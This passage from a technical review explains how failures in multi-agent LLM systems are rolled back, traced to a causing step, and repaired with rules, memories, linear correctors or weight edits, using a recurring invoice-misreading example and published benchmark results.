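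The restored copies exactly matched the saved state, but the saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states. When they failed 20% of the time, it differed in 20 of the 24. Five copies of the same state always matched one another, so a tester who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. Once the researchers also saved the generator's position, every restored run matched the original.

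The differences never changed the final result in this experiment. But in a working system, the missing part could be a wrong figure in an agent's long-term memory. The team would then go back to a point before the error and pick up the error again.

Rollback also has to cover any outside records that the agents have changed. Suppose the calculator has written the wrong total into the accounts database. If the company restores only the agents' messages, the wrong total will stay in the database, and the agents will carry on as if the mistake had never happened.

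### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring the agents' files will not bring back a letter that has already reached a customer. A *compensating action* is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund, a cancellation or a corrected letter. To use compensating actions, a designer has to decide in advance which one offsets each step, and in what order to take them if several steps have gone wrong.

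To show what happens without such guarantees, Xie and colleagues cite an example from SagaLLM, a 2025 system that provides them for teams of planning agents. After an airline cancels a flight, agents that rebook different parts of a trip at the same time can make conflicting bookings. Each agent has done its own job, but the team cannot roll back the bookings or check the trip as a whole.

Compensating for an error rarely undoes it completely. A customer billed €1.25 may have paid it and considered the matter closed, and a second letter asking for another €1,248.75 will annoy them even if it is correct. The same agents also produce the second letter, so it needs checking too.

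When no compensation would be good enough, the safest design puts the irreversible action last. The document chain already works this way, since only sending the letter is final. Besides checking each letter before it goes out, the company could ask a person to approve unusual amounts. It could also hold all letters until the evening, giving a central monitor time to notice if one office's totals look odd. Each letter should carry a unique number so that a rerun after a rollback does not send it twice.

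The experiments with restored runs took place in test environments, where nobody had received a letter or a payment, so they are not evidence about compensating actions.

### Defining the error that caused the failure

To prevent the same failure tomorrow, the company has to know which component caused it. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*, and most of them define the cause with a counterfactual test, which asks what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as follows. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if somebody had corrected step i and let the later steps unfold. In a failed run, step i is a *decisive error* if

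Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0.

Several steps can pass this test, so the *root cause* is the earliest:

i* = min{i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0}.

In the German invoice example, the failure appears in the letter, which the writer produced. But the writer correctly copied the total it received, so repairing the writer would not prevent the same wrong letter next time. If the extractor had read the amount as €1,250, the total and the letter would both have been right. The root cause is therefore step 1, although nobody could see a problem until step 3.

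The result of the test depends on what counts as correcting a step. The calculator in step 2 added its figures properly, so on one reading it has nothing to correct. But if correcting a step can mean replacing its total with the true one, the letter would come out right and step 2 would pass the test too. Choosing the earliest step that passes identifies the extractor here under either reading.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the source differently, as the point where failure became inevitable given each agent's duties. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, that agent is the source, because the team could still have recovered until then. Suppose the document company gave its reviewer the original invoice and told it to check the amounts, but the reviewer missed the error. The earliest-step rule would still point to the extractor,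 while this definition would point to the reviewer. Both agents need attention, and the choice of definition depends on whether the company wants to know which agent introduced the error or which should have stopped it.

### How often tracing methods are right

The usual test for tracing methods is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from hand-designed teams and average 51.6 steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the benchmark's original step accuracies as 25.5% on the shorter, algorithm-assembled set and 8.8% on the hand-designed set. Those figures are now outdated, and they were poor even at the time, because a random guess finds the right step in about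 19% of the shorter set.

Researchers have since tried several ways to locate the mistake. Liao and colleagues use a language model to reconstruct how information passed between steps, follow errors along those paths, and look separately for loops in which agents repeated themselves. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph of which steps depended on which, then estimates how much correcting each suspect step would improve the final answer. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to score every step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked recent models where the mistake was.

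| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not given | 29.6% | Not given | 23.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, best model | Not given | 53.2% | Not given | 24.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

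The rows are not a strict ranking. Wang and colleagues gave their method the correct final answer, which a company tracing a real failure often lacks. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a sample of 63 short and 28 long runs, so one more correct answer on the long runs would add 3.6 points. Overall, the best methods identify the right agent in two-thirds to four-fifths of runs, and the right step in about half of short runs and two-fifths of long ones.

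Much of the progress seems to come from better models. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, simple prompts identified the step that caused the failure in at most 18% of short runs and 7% of long ones. Claude Opus 4.8, also with a simple prompt, identified it in 46% and 39%. *BLADE* (2026), which examines how agents used the information they had, averaged 57.6% across five sets of failures, compared with 52.0% for a single prompt containing the whole log. A more elaborate method still helps, but a company could start with a strong model and a simple prompt.

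For a person checking the results, a shortlist may be more useful than a single answer. The correct step was among the top three suggestions from Zhu and colleagues' network in 60.3% of short runs and 30.5% of long ones. Three different random guesses would include it about 45% to 57% of the time on short runs but only about 13% of the time on long ones, so the shortlist is much more valuable on long runs.

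Tracing methods also differ in speed. The document chain described earlier has about 1,600 runs a day containing an error. The method of Wang and colleagues takes about 300 seconds per run, so tracing them all would take 133 hours of processing each day. Zhu and colleagues' network takes 0.61 seconds for a short run, and at that rate it would trace all 1,600 in about 16 minutes. Both estimates assume that the company already knows which runs failed.

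### What the logs contain

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's input, its instructions and the design of the system.

With complete records, the best method tested for reading logs identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the information about the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. This comparison is more convincing than one between benchmarks because the failures and the method stayed the same.

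In the German invoice case, a log of outputs shows only that the extractor wrote 1.25, which would be correct if the invoice were for €1.25. The mistake is visible only if the log also includes the invoice. To trace errors, a company should therefore store each agent's inputs centrally, even if it makes every repair locally.

### How reliable the labels are

A tracing method can score well without analyzing what went wrong if the labels follow a simple pattern. Naagarajan and Streif studied a single agent that served simulated airline and shop customers, and found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most failures, the agent had stopped too early or handed the customer to a human, rather than doing anything harmful, and the label marked the point where it gave up.

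To find real decisive errors, they replayed the agent's changes to the customer database and looked for the first one that made the correct result impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. On these, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Their definition is narrower than the one in Who&When, and a team of agents may fail differently. Still, the result shows that many failures consist of work nobody did, so there is no wrong step to correct.

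This also casts some doubt on a finding by Zheng and colleagues that small models seem to hold more information about the mistake than they express. When asked, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters named the right step in 12.7% of short runs, while a simple classifier reading its internal activity found it in 47.6%. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned where labels usually fall as well as what went wrong.

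In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 29 of the Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were both at fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a button that did not exist, and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so its low score is partly due to the labels.

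Another way to get reliable labels is to plant a failure in a successful run. *Who&When Pro* does this by replaying the run exactly up to some step and then introducing one failure, and has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *AgenTracer* uses planted faults and counterfactual replays to train an 8-billion-parameter tracing model, which beat much larger general models by up to 18 percentage points on Who&When. However, natural failures often lack the single clear cause that planted ones have.

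Sometimes a team fails because nobody could have completed the task as written. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether an AI judge could tell such failures from those caused by the agent in software engineering. When the judge could run the code and its tests, its agreement with people was 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models attributed too many failures to the task.

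### Confirming a cause by rerunning

A step is a decisive error if correcting it and continuing the run would lead to success. Most tracing methods never run this test. For Who&When, experts judged from the logs what would have happened, and the methods of Liao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use a language model to predict it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders examine 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

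*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains that patterns in logs can make a cause plausible, but only a controlled rerun tests it. To run such tests, Ma and colleagues built a system that divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and reruns everything after it. The proposed cause gains support if the run now succeeds, but it was wrong if the agents follow the edit and the run still fails.

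The reruns turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of web and research tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. On the web and research tasks, they confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed causes, leaving many unresolved. One reason may be that the system could change the orchestrator's instructions but not the other agents' abilities. If a browsing agent cannot search within a page, a better instruction to search the page will not help, and the failed rerun does not show whether the original instruction was at fault.

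Chen and colleagues also tried reruns, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the reruns covered only three steps after the change, so they often could not show whether the whole task would have succeeded.

A successful rerun can also be luck, since agents' answers vary from run to run. To account for this, researchers can also rerun the same case without the edit. If 20 of 100 unedited reruns succeed and 60 of 100 edited ones do, the edit probably accounts for about 40 of the successes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report such comparisons and to measure how closely a restored run matches the original. That measurement had not been reported for any of the methods they reviewed.

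Even careful rerunning can miss the source of an error. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) planted faults in systems that answer a question through several searches, each building on the last, and let the later steps run again. Two methods, one of which repaired and retested individual steps, located only 25% to 48% of the faults in the second and third searches. Later steps can partly make up for an earlier fault and hide the evidence of where it began, so an agent may have enough information to answer the question even when an investigator has too little to find the fault.

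### Failures with several causes

Suppose the extractor misreads the amount on an invoice and the writer, independently, gets the payment date wrong. Correcting either step alone still leaves an error in the letter. No single step passes the counterfactual test, so by the strict definition the run has no decisive error.

When several steps contribute to a failure, Wang and colleagues choose the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In one example, a team had to find the character missing from a short computer program. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. Correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not fully solved the problem, so they named step 12 as the decisive error.

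That choice depends partly on the order in which the method corrects the steps. It starts at the beginning of the run and credits each step with the improvement that correcting it adds once all earlier steps are right. In the invoice example, correcting the extractor first leaves the letter wrong, so the extractor gets no credit. Correcting the writer next makes the letter right, so the writer gets all of it. The opposite order would give all the credit to the extractor. The method also estimates each improvement by having a model simulate the outcome. The step it identifies is a good place to start, but other steps may need repair too.

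The opposite problem occurs when any one of several repairs would be enough. Ma and colleagues found runs that different edits could each rescue on their own. For instance, an orchestrator could give a clearer instruction, or the agent receiving it could ask what it meant. The company cannot tell from the logs which of these to change, so it has to consider which repair is cheaper and which would prevent more future failures.

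Fixing one error can also reveal another. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which works with robots that sort and move objects, gives the example of a command with a misspelled setting. Correcting the spelling lets the command run, which reveals that it was the wrong command for the task. The system therefore allows several diagnoses for one run and keeps a correction only if a rerun gets further than before. The document company could do the same with its letter by correcting the amount, rerunning the chain, noticing the wrong date, correcting that, and rerunning the chain again. It would then have confirmed two faults in two different agents, and each would need a lasting repair.

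## Correcting one system without retraining it

Once the company knows that the extractor misread a German invoice, it needs a repair that will also work on the next one. The Leicester group's corrector could do this without changing the extractor itself. Gorban and colleagues set four requirements for an ideal corrector:

- It is simple.
- It does not damage the system's skills where the system already works well.
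- It learns quickly, from a direct calculation and not from many rounds of adjustment.
- It can take on new mistakes without destroying earlier fixes.

A corrector consists of a classifier that flags situations with a high risk of error and a new decision for those situations. The classifier works in much the same way for any AI system, but the new decision depends on the task. A pedestrian detector can drop a doubtful detection. The document company still needs a figure, so it might send the invoice to a person or have the extractor read it again with a note about German punctuation.

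Because the corrector is a separate device, the company can remove it and get the original extractor back. The company can also treat the extractor and its corrector as a new system and add a second corrector. Gorban and colleagues call this arrangement a cascade.

### Building a corrector

The procedure in *Blessing of dimensionality* has seven steps:

1. **Collect signals.** For each case, record numbers that describe what the system was doing, such as its inputs, its outputs and the activity inside its neural network. With n numbers, each case is a point in n-dimensional space. Somebody also labels each case as correct or wrong.
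2. **Centre the points.** Subtract the average of all cases, so that the cloud of points surrounds zero.
3. **Drop minor directions.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points vary most. Keep those and discard directions with almost no variation, because the next step would otherwise divide by a number close to zero.
4. **Whiten.** Rescale the points so that they vary equally in every remaining direction and the directions are uncorrelated.
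5. **Cluster the errors.** Put similar errors in the same group.
6. **Calculate a Fisher discriminant for each cluster.** This is a weighted sum of the signals that gives the errors high scores and other cases low ones. The weights are w = (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the errors and of all other cases, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how the signals vary separately and together.
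7. **Set the threshold.** Use the lowest score of any known error in the cluster, so that the corrector catches them all. From then on, it flags any new case that scores at least this much.

In an invented example, the extractor has three internal signals that vary independently. On ordinary documents they average 50, 20 and 7, with standard deviations of 10, 2 and 0.001. The company knows of two misread invoices, with signals of (60, 26, 7) and (65, 25, 7).

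Centring turns these into (10, 6, 0) and (15, 5, 0). The third signal hardly varies, so the company drops it. Dividing the other two by their standard deviations gives (1, 3) and (1.5, 2.5), which are close enough to form one cluster with an average of (1.25, 2.75). Errors are rare, so the other documents average about (0, 0) and their covariance matrix is close to the identity matrix. The errors' own covariance matrix has 0.125 on the diagonal and −0.125 elsewhere. The formula then gives weights of 1.4 and 2.6, so a document with whitened signals (a, b) scores

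1.4a + 2.6b.

The two known errors score 9.2 and 8.6, which puts the threshold at 8.6. A typical document at (0.5, 1) scores 3.3 and passes. Another misread invoice at (1.2, 2.9) scores 9.2, so the corrector catches it, but one at (1, 2.6) scores 8.2 and passes. A correct but unusual document at (3, 2) scores 9.4 and causes a false alarm. If the signals follow a bell curve, the corrector will wrongly flag about 2 correct documents in 1,000.

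The calculation is fast. Its running time grows mainly in proportion to the number of cases, plus the time needed to invert one matrix. A support vector machine, which searches for the best dividing plane, typically takes time that grows with the square or cube of the number of cases.

### Why one plane can isolate an error

All points with the same score lie on a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In higher dimensions it is called a hyperplane, shortened here to "plane". The corrector flags every point on the far side of its plane.

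A linear boundary that cuts off one error usually cuts off many correct cases too when there are two signals, but usually not when there are 100. After whitening, each signal has a standard deviation of 1, so a point's squared distance from the centre averages n, the number of signals, and a typical point is about √n from the centre. In any one direction, however, the other points still have a standard deviation of 1. With two signals, a typical error is 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, and about 8% of bell-shaped data lie further out in that direction. With 100 signals, it is 10 standard deviations out, and fewer than one point in 10²³ lies beyond it.

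Real distances vary, and points near the centre are harder to isolate. Gorban and colleagues also tested the effect on artificial data in their 2016 work on pedestrian detection. They drew 10,000 random points, placed a plane through each at right angles to the line from the centre, and counted how many points had no others beyond their plane. They repeated this 50 times for each setting. The table gives the median share of points isolated this way.

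| Dimensions | Bell-shaped data | Data spread evenly in a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 15.7% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 94.7% |
| 30 | 98.2% | 99.9% |

A *stochastic separation theorem* turns this observation into a guarantee. The simplest version assumes that M points are drawn independently and evenly from a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For any r between 0 and 1, the probability that such a plane separates every point from all the others is at least

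1 − M · rⁿ − ½M(M − 1) · (1 − r²)ⁿᐟ².

The first subtracted term accounts for the chance that some point lies within distance r of the centre, and the second for the chance that a point lies in the cap cut off by another point's plane. A cap that starts at distance r from the centre fits inside half a ball of radius √(1 − r²). The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so in high dimensions the cap takes up almost none of the unit ball's volume.

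For 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions, with r = 0.8, the first subtraction is 2.7 million × 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0006. The second uses 0.6¹⁰⁰ and is less than a billionth. So with probability above 0.999, a plane can separate each point from all the rest. In 10 dimensions, the same formula gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

A neural network's signals are unlikely to fill a ball evenly, so the 2018 paper on linear discriminants extends the result to many other distributions, including some in which the points are neither independent nor identically distributed. The main condition is roughly that no tiny region contains a large share of the points. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in 100 dimensions where the points may be up to 37,600 times as dense in some places as they would be if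 spread evenly. Even then, up to 8.28 million points are all separable from one another with a probability of at least 0.99, with each plane placed at only 80% of its point's distance from the centre.

The same ease of correction means that someone could also alter a system covertly.

### Intrinsic dimension

The n in these formulas is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, the number of dimensions that the data effectively fill. This can be smaller than the number of signals the company records. If 4,000 signals all rise and fall together, the points lie along a line and behave like one-dimensional data. Researchers have several ways of estimating intrinsic dimension.

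The number of useful dimensions in a system's data can be surprisingly low. The 2021 paper describes a test for toxic chemicals that produced 522,242 numbers for each of 62 substances. Five combinations of them were enough to identify more than 90% of the irritating substances and more than 90% of the harmless ones. In the pedestrian detector, each image produced 4,096 signals, but two standard tests suggested keeping only 13 or 45 principal components, depending on the test.

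Gorban and colleagues tested the effect on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. A face-recognition network had turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 57 principal components. They then measured how often a plane drawn for one photograph failed to separate it from another, and compared this failure rate with the rate for points spread evenly over spheres of different dimensions. The photographs were about as easy to separate as such points in 14 to 27 dimensions, depending on where the planes were placed and whether the count included other photographs of the same person.

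*Blessing of dimensionality* gives a rule of thumb that separation should work with probability above 99% for up to about a million points if at least 100 dimensions remain after whitening. Below about 10 dimensions, it recommends methods that can draw curved boundaries. It calls the range in between a "no man's land" with no theoretically justified, efficient method. It also warns that checking the assumptions beforehand is practically impossible, so a company has to test the corrected system.

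High dimension does not help if an error looks exactly like a correct case. The researchers could not separate some photographs from others, wherever they put the planes. When they inspected the images, they found two identical pairs with different names, which were labeling mistakes. The document company could have the same problem even with correct labels. If the extractor's signals are identical for a German price of 1.250 and an English weight of 1.250 kg, no corrector that relies on those signals can fix the first without spoiling the second. The corrector would need another signal, such as the supplier's country.

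### Known errors and future ones

The theorems above concern an error that the company has already found. A corrector that blocked only that invoice would be nearly useless, because the company will probably never receive an identical one. The corrector must also catch similar errors, which is harder.

The 2021 paper gives a sense of how much harder this is by replacing single points with small balls, each containing a group of similar cases, and working out when a plane can separate one ball from all the others. In 100 dimensions, with balls a tenth as wide as the whole space, the guarantee covers about 93,000 balls at a probability of 0.99. With the same settings, the formula for separating one random point from a fixed set covers about 9 × 10¹⁸ points. These are lower limits, so a plane may separate more in practice. But the difference shows that a company can't use the figures for single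 points to predict how well a corrector will handle new errors.

The threshold controls part of this trade-off. Moving the plane towards the centre catches more variations of the known error but also more correct cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what lies near the error. A plane at 80% of the distance failed to isolate 4,058 of the photographs. In all but 55 of these cases, though, the only other photographs beyond the plane showed the same person, so the plane had generalised in the way a corrector needs to.

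The result is encouraging, but the network that produced the 128 numbers had learned to place pictures of one person close together, whereas extractors aren't trained to place their German-punctuation mistakes together. One corrector can cover many future invoices if those mistakes do share a region, but each mistake will need its own correction if they are scattered among correct cases.

### Experiments on pedestrian detection

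The 2016 experiments used a neural network trained on 114,000 images of pedestrians and 375,000 other images. It classified every training image correctly, but on new images and video it sometimes detected a pedestrian where there was none. The corrector had to remove these false detections and keep the correct ones.

A Fisher discriminant with whitening and 50 principal components removed one target error and kept all 114,000 real pedestrians. Gorban and colleagues repeated this for 25 randomly chosen errors, each with its own plane, and got the same result every time. A version without whitening also removed its target error but lost about 2.1% of the real pedestrians on average, or roughly 2,400.

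Using one plane for all 25 errors was harder. With 50 components, the plane could not remove them all without losing some pedestrians, but with more than 87 it could. The theory predicts that unrelated errors are difficult to combine. If m errors have nothing in common, a plane that catches them all has to move inwards to about 1/√m of the distance possible for one error, which is a fifth of the distance for 25 errors. Similar errors do not have this problem, so the construction procedure clusters errors first.

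A cascade of two planes can also help. If the first plane cuts off the error together with a few correct cases, the second only has to separate the error from those few. In n dimensions, a plane can always separate one point from up to n others if the points are in general position (for instance, no three lie on one line). A corrector that acts only on cases beyond both planes can therefore handle far more data than one that uses a single plane.

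The team also tested correctors on video from the streets of Nottingham, in which the detector had found 2,896 real pedestrians and made 189 false detections. A Fisher discriminant built from a single false detection removed it without affecting the real ones. As the researchers added more errors to the same discriminant, it began to remove real pedestrians too. It also removed considerably more false detections than they had used to build it, which suggests that it can catch some similar errors. But nearby frames of a video look almost the same, so this is weak evidence that it would catch errors on a different street.

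For comparison, the researchers built planes with a support vector machine. This removed 13 false detections from the Nottingham video without losing any real ones, and it did less damage than the Fisher discriminant when there were many errors to remove. It generalised less, however. On two other videos, the results were quite different from each other:

| Video | False detections before | After | Real pedestrians before | After |
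|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH Linthescher | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

On the first video, the corrector removed 31 false detections and one real pedestrian. On the second, it removed all nine false detections but also 118 real pedestrians, about 13 for each false detection. A driver-assistance system would be much worse off with the second corrector. The researchers built a new corrector for each video, so the zeros in the table do not show that a corrector from one video would work on the next.

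### Several correctors and a dispatcher

As errors accumulate, one plane becomes less suitable. The 2021 paper proposes a *multi-corrector*, made up of several simple correctors and a dispatcher. The dispatcher compares each new case with the known clusters and sends it to the corrector for the closest one. In the document company, one corrector might handle German punctuation and another faint scans. When someone reports a new error, the dispatcher updates the clusters, and only the affected corrector has to learn.

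Gorban and colleagues tested this design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. They trained a neural network on every class except trucks. It classified 73% of new images correctly, which was poor even for 2021 and left plenty of errors for the corrector to find.

In one task, the multi-corrector used 393 of the network's signals to predict whether the network's answer was wrong. The tested version reversed the clustering, sorting the correct cases into 10 groups and separating the errors from each group. It caught about 70% of the errors and accepted about 70% of the correct answers.

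On 9,000 new images, a network that is right 73% of the time makes 2,430 errors. The corrector would catch about 1,700 of these, but it would also reject about 1,970 correct answers. Among the answers it accepted, the error rate would fall from 27% to about 14%. This helps if a person can review the 3,670 rejected images. Otherwise, the company loses more correct answers than wrong ones. The result falls far short of the near-perfect separation in the theorems, probably because the network's errors were mixed in with its correct answers and the corrector had to recognise errors it had not seen before.

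In the other task, the multi-corrector added truck recognition to the system without retraining the network. Building it with 10 clusters and 20 principal components took 1.32 seconds, while training the original network had taken about 10.5 hours on the same laptop. The comparison somewhat favours the corrector, which relied on what the network had already learned about images and needed all 50,000 labelled training images. Gorban and colleagues do not present it as a replacement for deeper retraining.

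More clusters helped at first, but the benefit levelled off at about 10. With 300 clusters and 100 components, the multi-corrector began to fit accidental features of the training images, although it still did about as well on new images as the version with 10 clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 components, performance collapsed. Each cluster had about 170 images on average, which is too few to estimate how 300 signals vary together. More signals make it easier to separate known errors, but the company needs more examples to place the planes reliably.

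### Guarantees that do not depend on dimension

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the data meet the theorems' conditions. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* avoids the problem with a simpler corrector that only accepts or rejects a classifier's answer. It doesn't require the data to have a particular dimension or distribution.

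The corrector first reduces the signals to a single score, for which the designer can choose any formula. The designer then takes a set of labelled cases and, for each answer the classifier can give, looks at the scores of the cases where that answer was wrong. To reject 90% of these known errors, the designer sets the threshold so that 90% of them score at or below it. On new cases the share may be lower, since the known errors are only a sample. With M known errors and a target share Δ, the probability of rejecting a new error is at least

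(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²)),

for whichever ε makes this largest. Here ε is an allowance for the difference between the sample and the full population, and the second bracket is a lower limit on the chance that the allowance is large enough. With 1,000 known errors and Δ = 0.9, the best ε is about 0.054, which gives 0.846 × 0.994, or 84%. The guarantee depends heavily on how many errors the company has labelled:

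| Known errors | Guaranteed rate of rejecting new errors, with a target of 90% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 57% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

A similar formula bounds how often the corrector rejects correct answers. If 5% of 10,000 known correct answers fall on the wrong side of the threshold, the corrector will accept a new correct answer at least 93% of the time. These bounds hold for any distribution, so actual performance may be better.

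The guarantees hold only if the labelled cases are independent of one another and played no part in training the classifier or choosing the scoring formula. A company with 100 known errors therefore can't use all of them both to build the corrector and to calibrate it. New cases must also come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If an office receives its first German invoices this month, a corrector calibrated on last month's documents has no guarantee for them. This limitation is serious because such changes are one reason AI systems make errors.

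Even an accurate corrector can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an office processes 1,000 documents a day and the extractor misreads 10 of them. A corrector that rejects 84% of errors and accepts 93% of correct answers will catch about 8 of the misreadings but also reject about 70 documents that were read correctly, so only about one rejection in nine will be right. That may be acceptable if a rejection just triggers a comparison with the purchase order, but it would take a lot of staff time if a person had to read each rejected document.

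The theorem covers classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, whereas a language model can write anything. To apply it to an agent, the company has to pick out a decision with a few possible outcomes. For example, the extractor treats a full stop as either a decimal point or a thousands separator. The company could record the model's internal activity as it writes each figure, label a sample of these decisions, and use the sample to build a corrector that rejects doubtful ones. This would not work directly for a drafted letter, which can be wrong in countless ways, but the company could build a corrector for one specific defect, such as promising a refund to a customer who owes money.

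### Other repairs for a language-model agent

The simplest way to correct a language-model agent is often to add a rule to its instructions. The company could tell the extractor that a full stop followed by exactly three digits marks thousands on German invoices. Adding the rule takes minutes and requires no access to the model's internal signals, and the rule is easy to delete. It also covers future invoices, because it addresses the cause of the error.

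Adding an instruction worked well in Anthropic's shop, but the fault-injection tests showed that models differ in how closely they follow instructions. Each new instruction therefore needs testing on the model that will receive it.

Rules also accumulate. If each takes 40 tokens, 100 rules add 4,000 tokens to every document, or 4 million a day for one office, even when a document needs none of them. Somebody also has to notice if two rules conflict, and 100 rules make 4,950 pairs. The company can avoid some of this with a memory, which stores past mistakes and their corrections outside the instructions. A search then adds only the entries that resemble the current document. The repair depends on that search, which may miss the right entry or bring up a misleading one.

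An *external edit store* goes further by holding replacement answers, each paired with the type of situation it applies to. If a new input is close enough to an entry's situation, the store supplies that entry's answer, and otherwise the model responds as usual. The design is nearly the same as a corrector's, with a test for the situation and a new decision, and it has the same trade-off. A strict test misses variations of the error, while a loose one overrides correct answers. These wrong overrides also add up across entries. If each of 100 entries wrongly overrides one correct answer in 10,000, and they do so on different inputs, together they override about 1% of correct answers. Gorban and colleagues likewise expect that each added corrector may make the next one less likely to succeed.

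The remaining option is to edit the model's weights directly, without a full round of training. Part of a neural network multiplies a list of input signals k by a matrix of weights W to produce an output Wk. Suppose the company wants this input to produce a different output, v. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this gives the new matrix

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit works for the chosen input. For any other input q, the output changes by

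(v − Wk) · (kᵀq) / (kᵀk).

Editing a layer's output for one input, k, also changes its output for another input, q, unless q is at right angles to k or the edit changed nothing. Two random directions in n dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of 1/√n. In a layer with 4,096 input signals, one edit therefore shifts the output for an unrelated input of the same size by about 1/64 of the intended change, or 1.6%.

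After many edits, these small shifts add up. If their directions are random, N edits of equal size shift an unrelated output by about √(N/n) times the size of one edit. With n = 4,096 dimensions, that is 16% after 100 edits and 100% after 4,096. Edits disturb one another in the same way, so a later edit can weaken an earlier one. Related inputs overlap more than random ones, and a low intrinsic dimension makes overlap more common, so a real model could reach these levels sooner. An editor can reduce the damage by choosing changes perpendicular to important inputs, but at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to one another in 4,096 dimensions. The calculation covers a single layer and leaves out the effects of later layers, so it explains why edits interfere but does not predict when a particular model will fail.

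| Repair | What the company needs | Effect on unrelated cases | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added rule | A fault that somebody can describe | The agent reads the rule every time | Delete the rule |
| Memory of past mistakes | A store and a good search | Harm if the search finds a misleading entry | Delete the entry |
| Corrector or external edit store | Labelled errors and a way to recognise similar cases | Harm if it overrides a correct answer | Remove the device or the entry |
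| Weight edit | Access to the weights | A small change for most inputs | Subtract the change or restore a saved copy |

A weight edit, like retraining, would affect every agent that runs on the shared model, unless the company ran a separate copy for the faulty extractor.

Adding a rule is the obvious first repair for the German invoices, since the fault is easy to describe. A corrector makes more sense when the company has collected many similar mistakes and nobody can explain what they have in common. If the company rents its model and cannot see the internal signals, it can still build a corrector from the inputs and outputs, but it will have less information for telling errors from correct work.

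## Passing a correction on, or retraining the shared model

If the document company gives one office's extractor a corrector for German invoices, the extractors in the other 39 offices will keep misreading those invoices. The company can pass the correction on to the other extractors, or it can retrain the shared model so that no extractor needs it.

Passing a correction on is easy when the systems are identical. All 40 extractors run on the same model with the same instructions, so an invoice produces much the same internal signals in each, and the company can copy the corrector or the added rule. A corrector does not work on a different system, because its weights were fitted to the original system's signals. The other system needs its own corrector, so somebody has to find out which of its answers are wrong.

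### A teacher and a student

Tyukin and colleagues automated that search, using a stronger neural network as the teacher and a small pedestrian recogniser as the student. A program groups the cases where their answers differ, and the student gets a corrector for each group. The method uses only the teacher's answers, so the two systems can have completely different designs. The researchers also assumed that nobody could see inside the student, so they calculated the signals for the correctors from the images in a separate step.

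In the 2018 version of the experiment, the student had 2,016 adjustable weights and the teacher about 725,000. On the Nottingham video, the student's detections included about 2,000 real pedestrians and 800 false ones. Tyukin and colleagues held out 10% of all detections for testing. They grouped the other 90% of the false detections into 30 clusters of about 25 each and built correctors from them. They repeated this with ten different splits.

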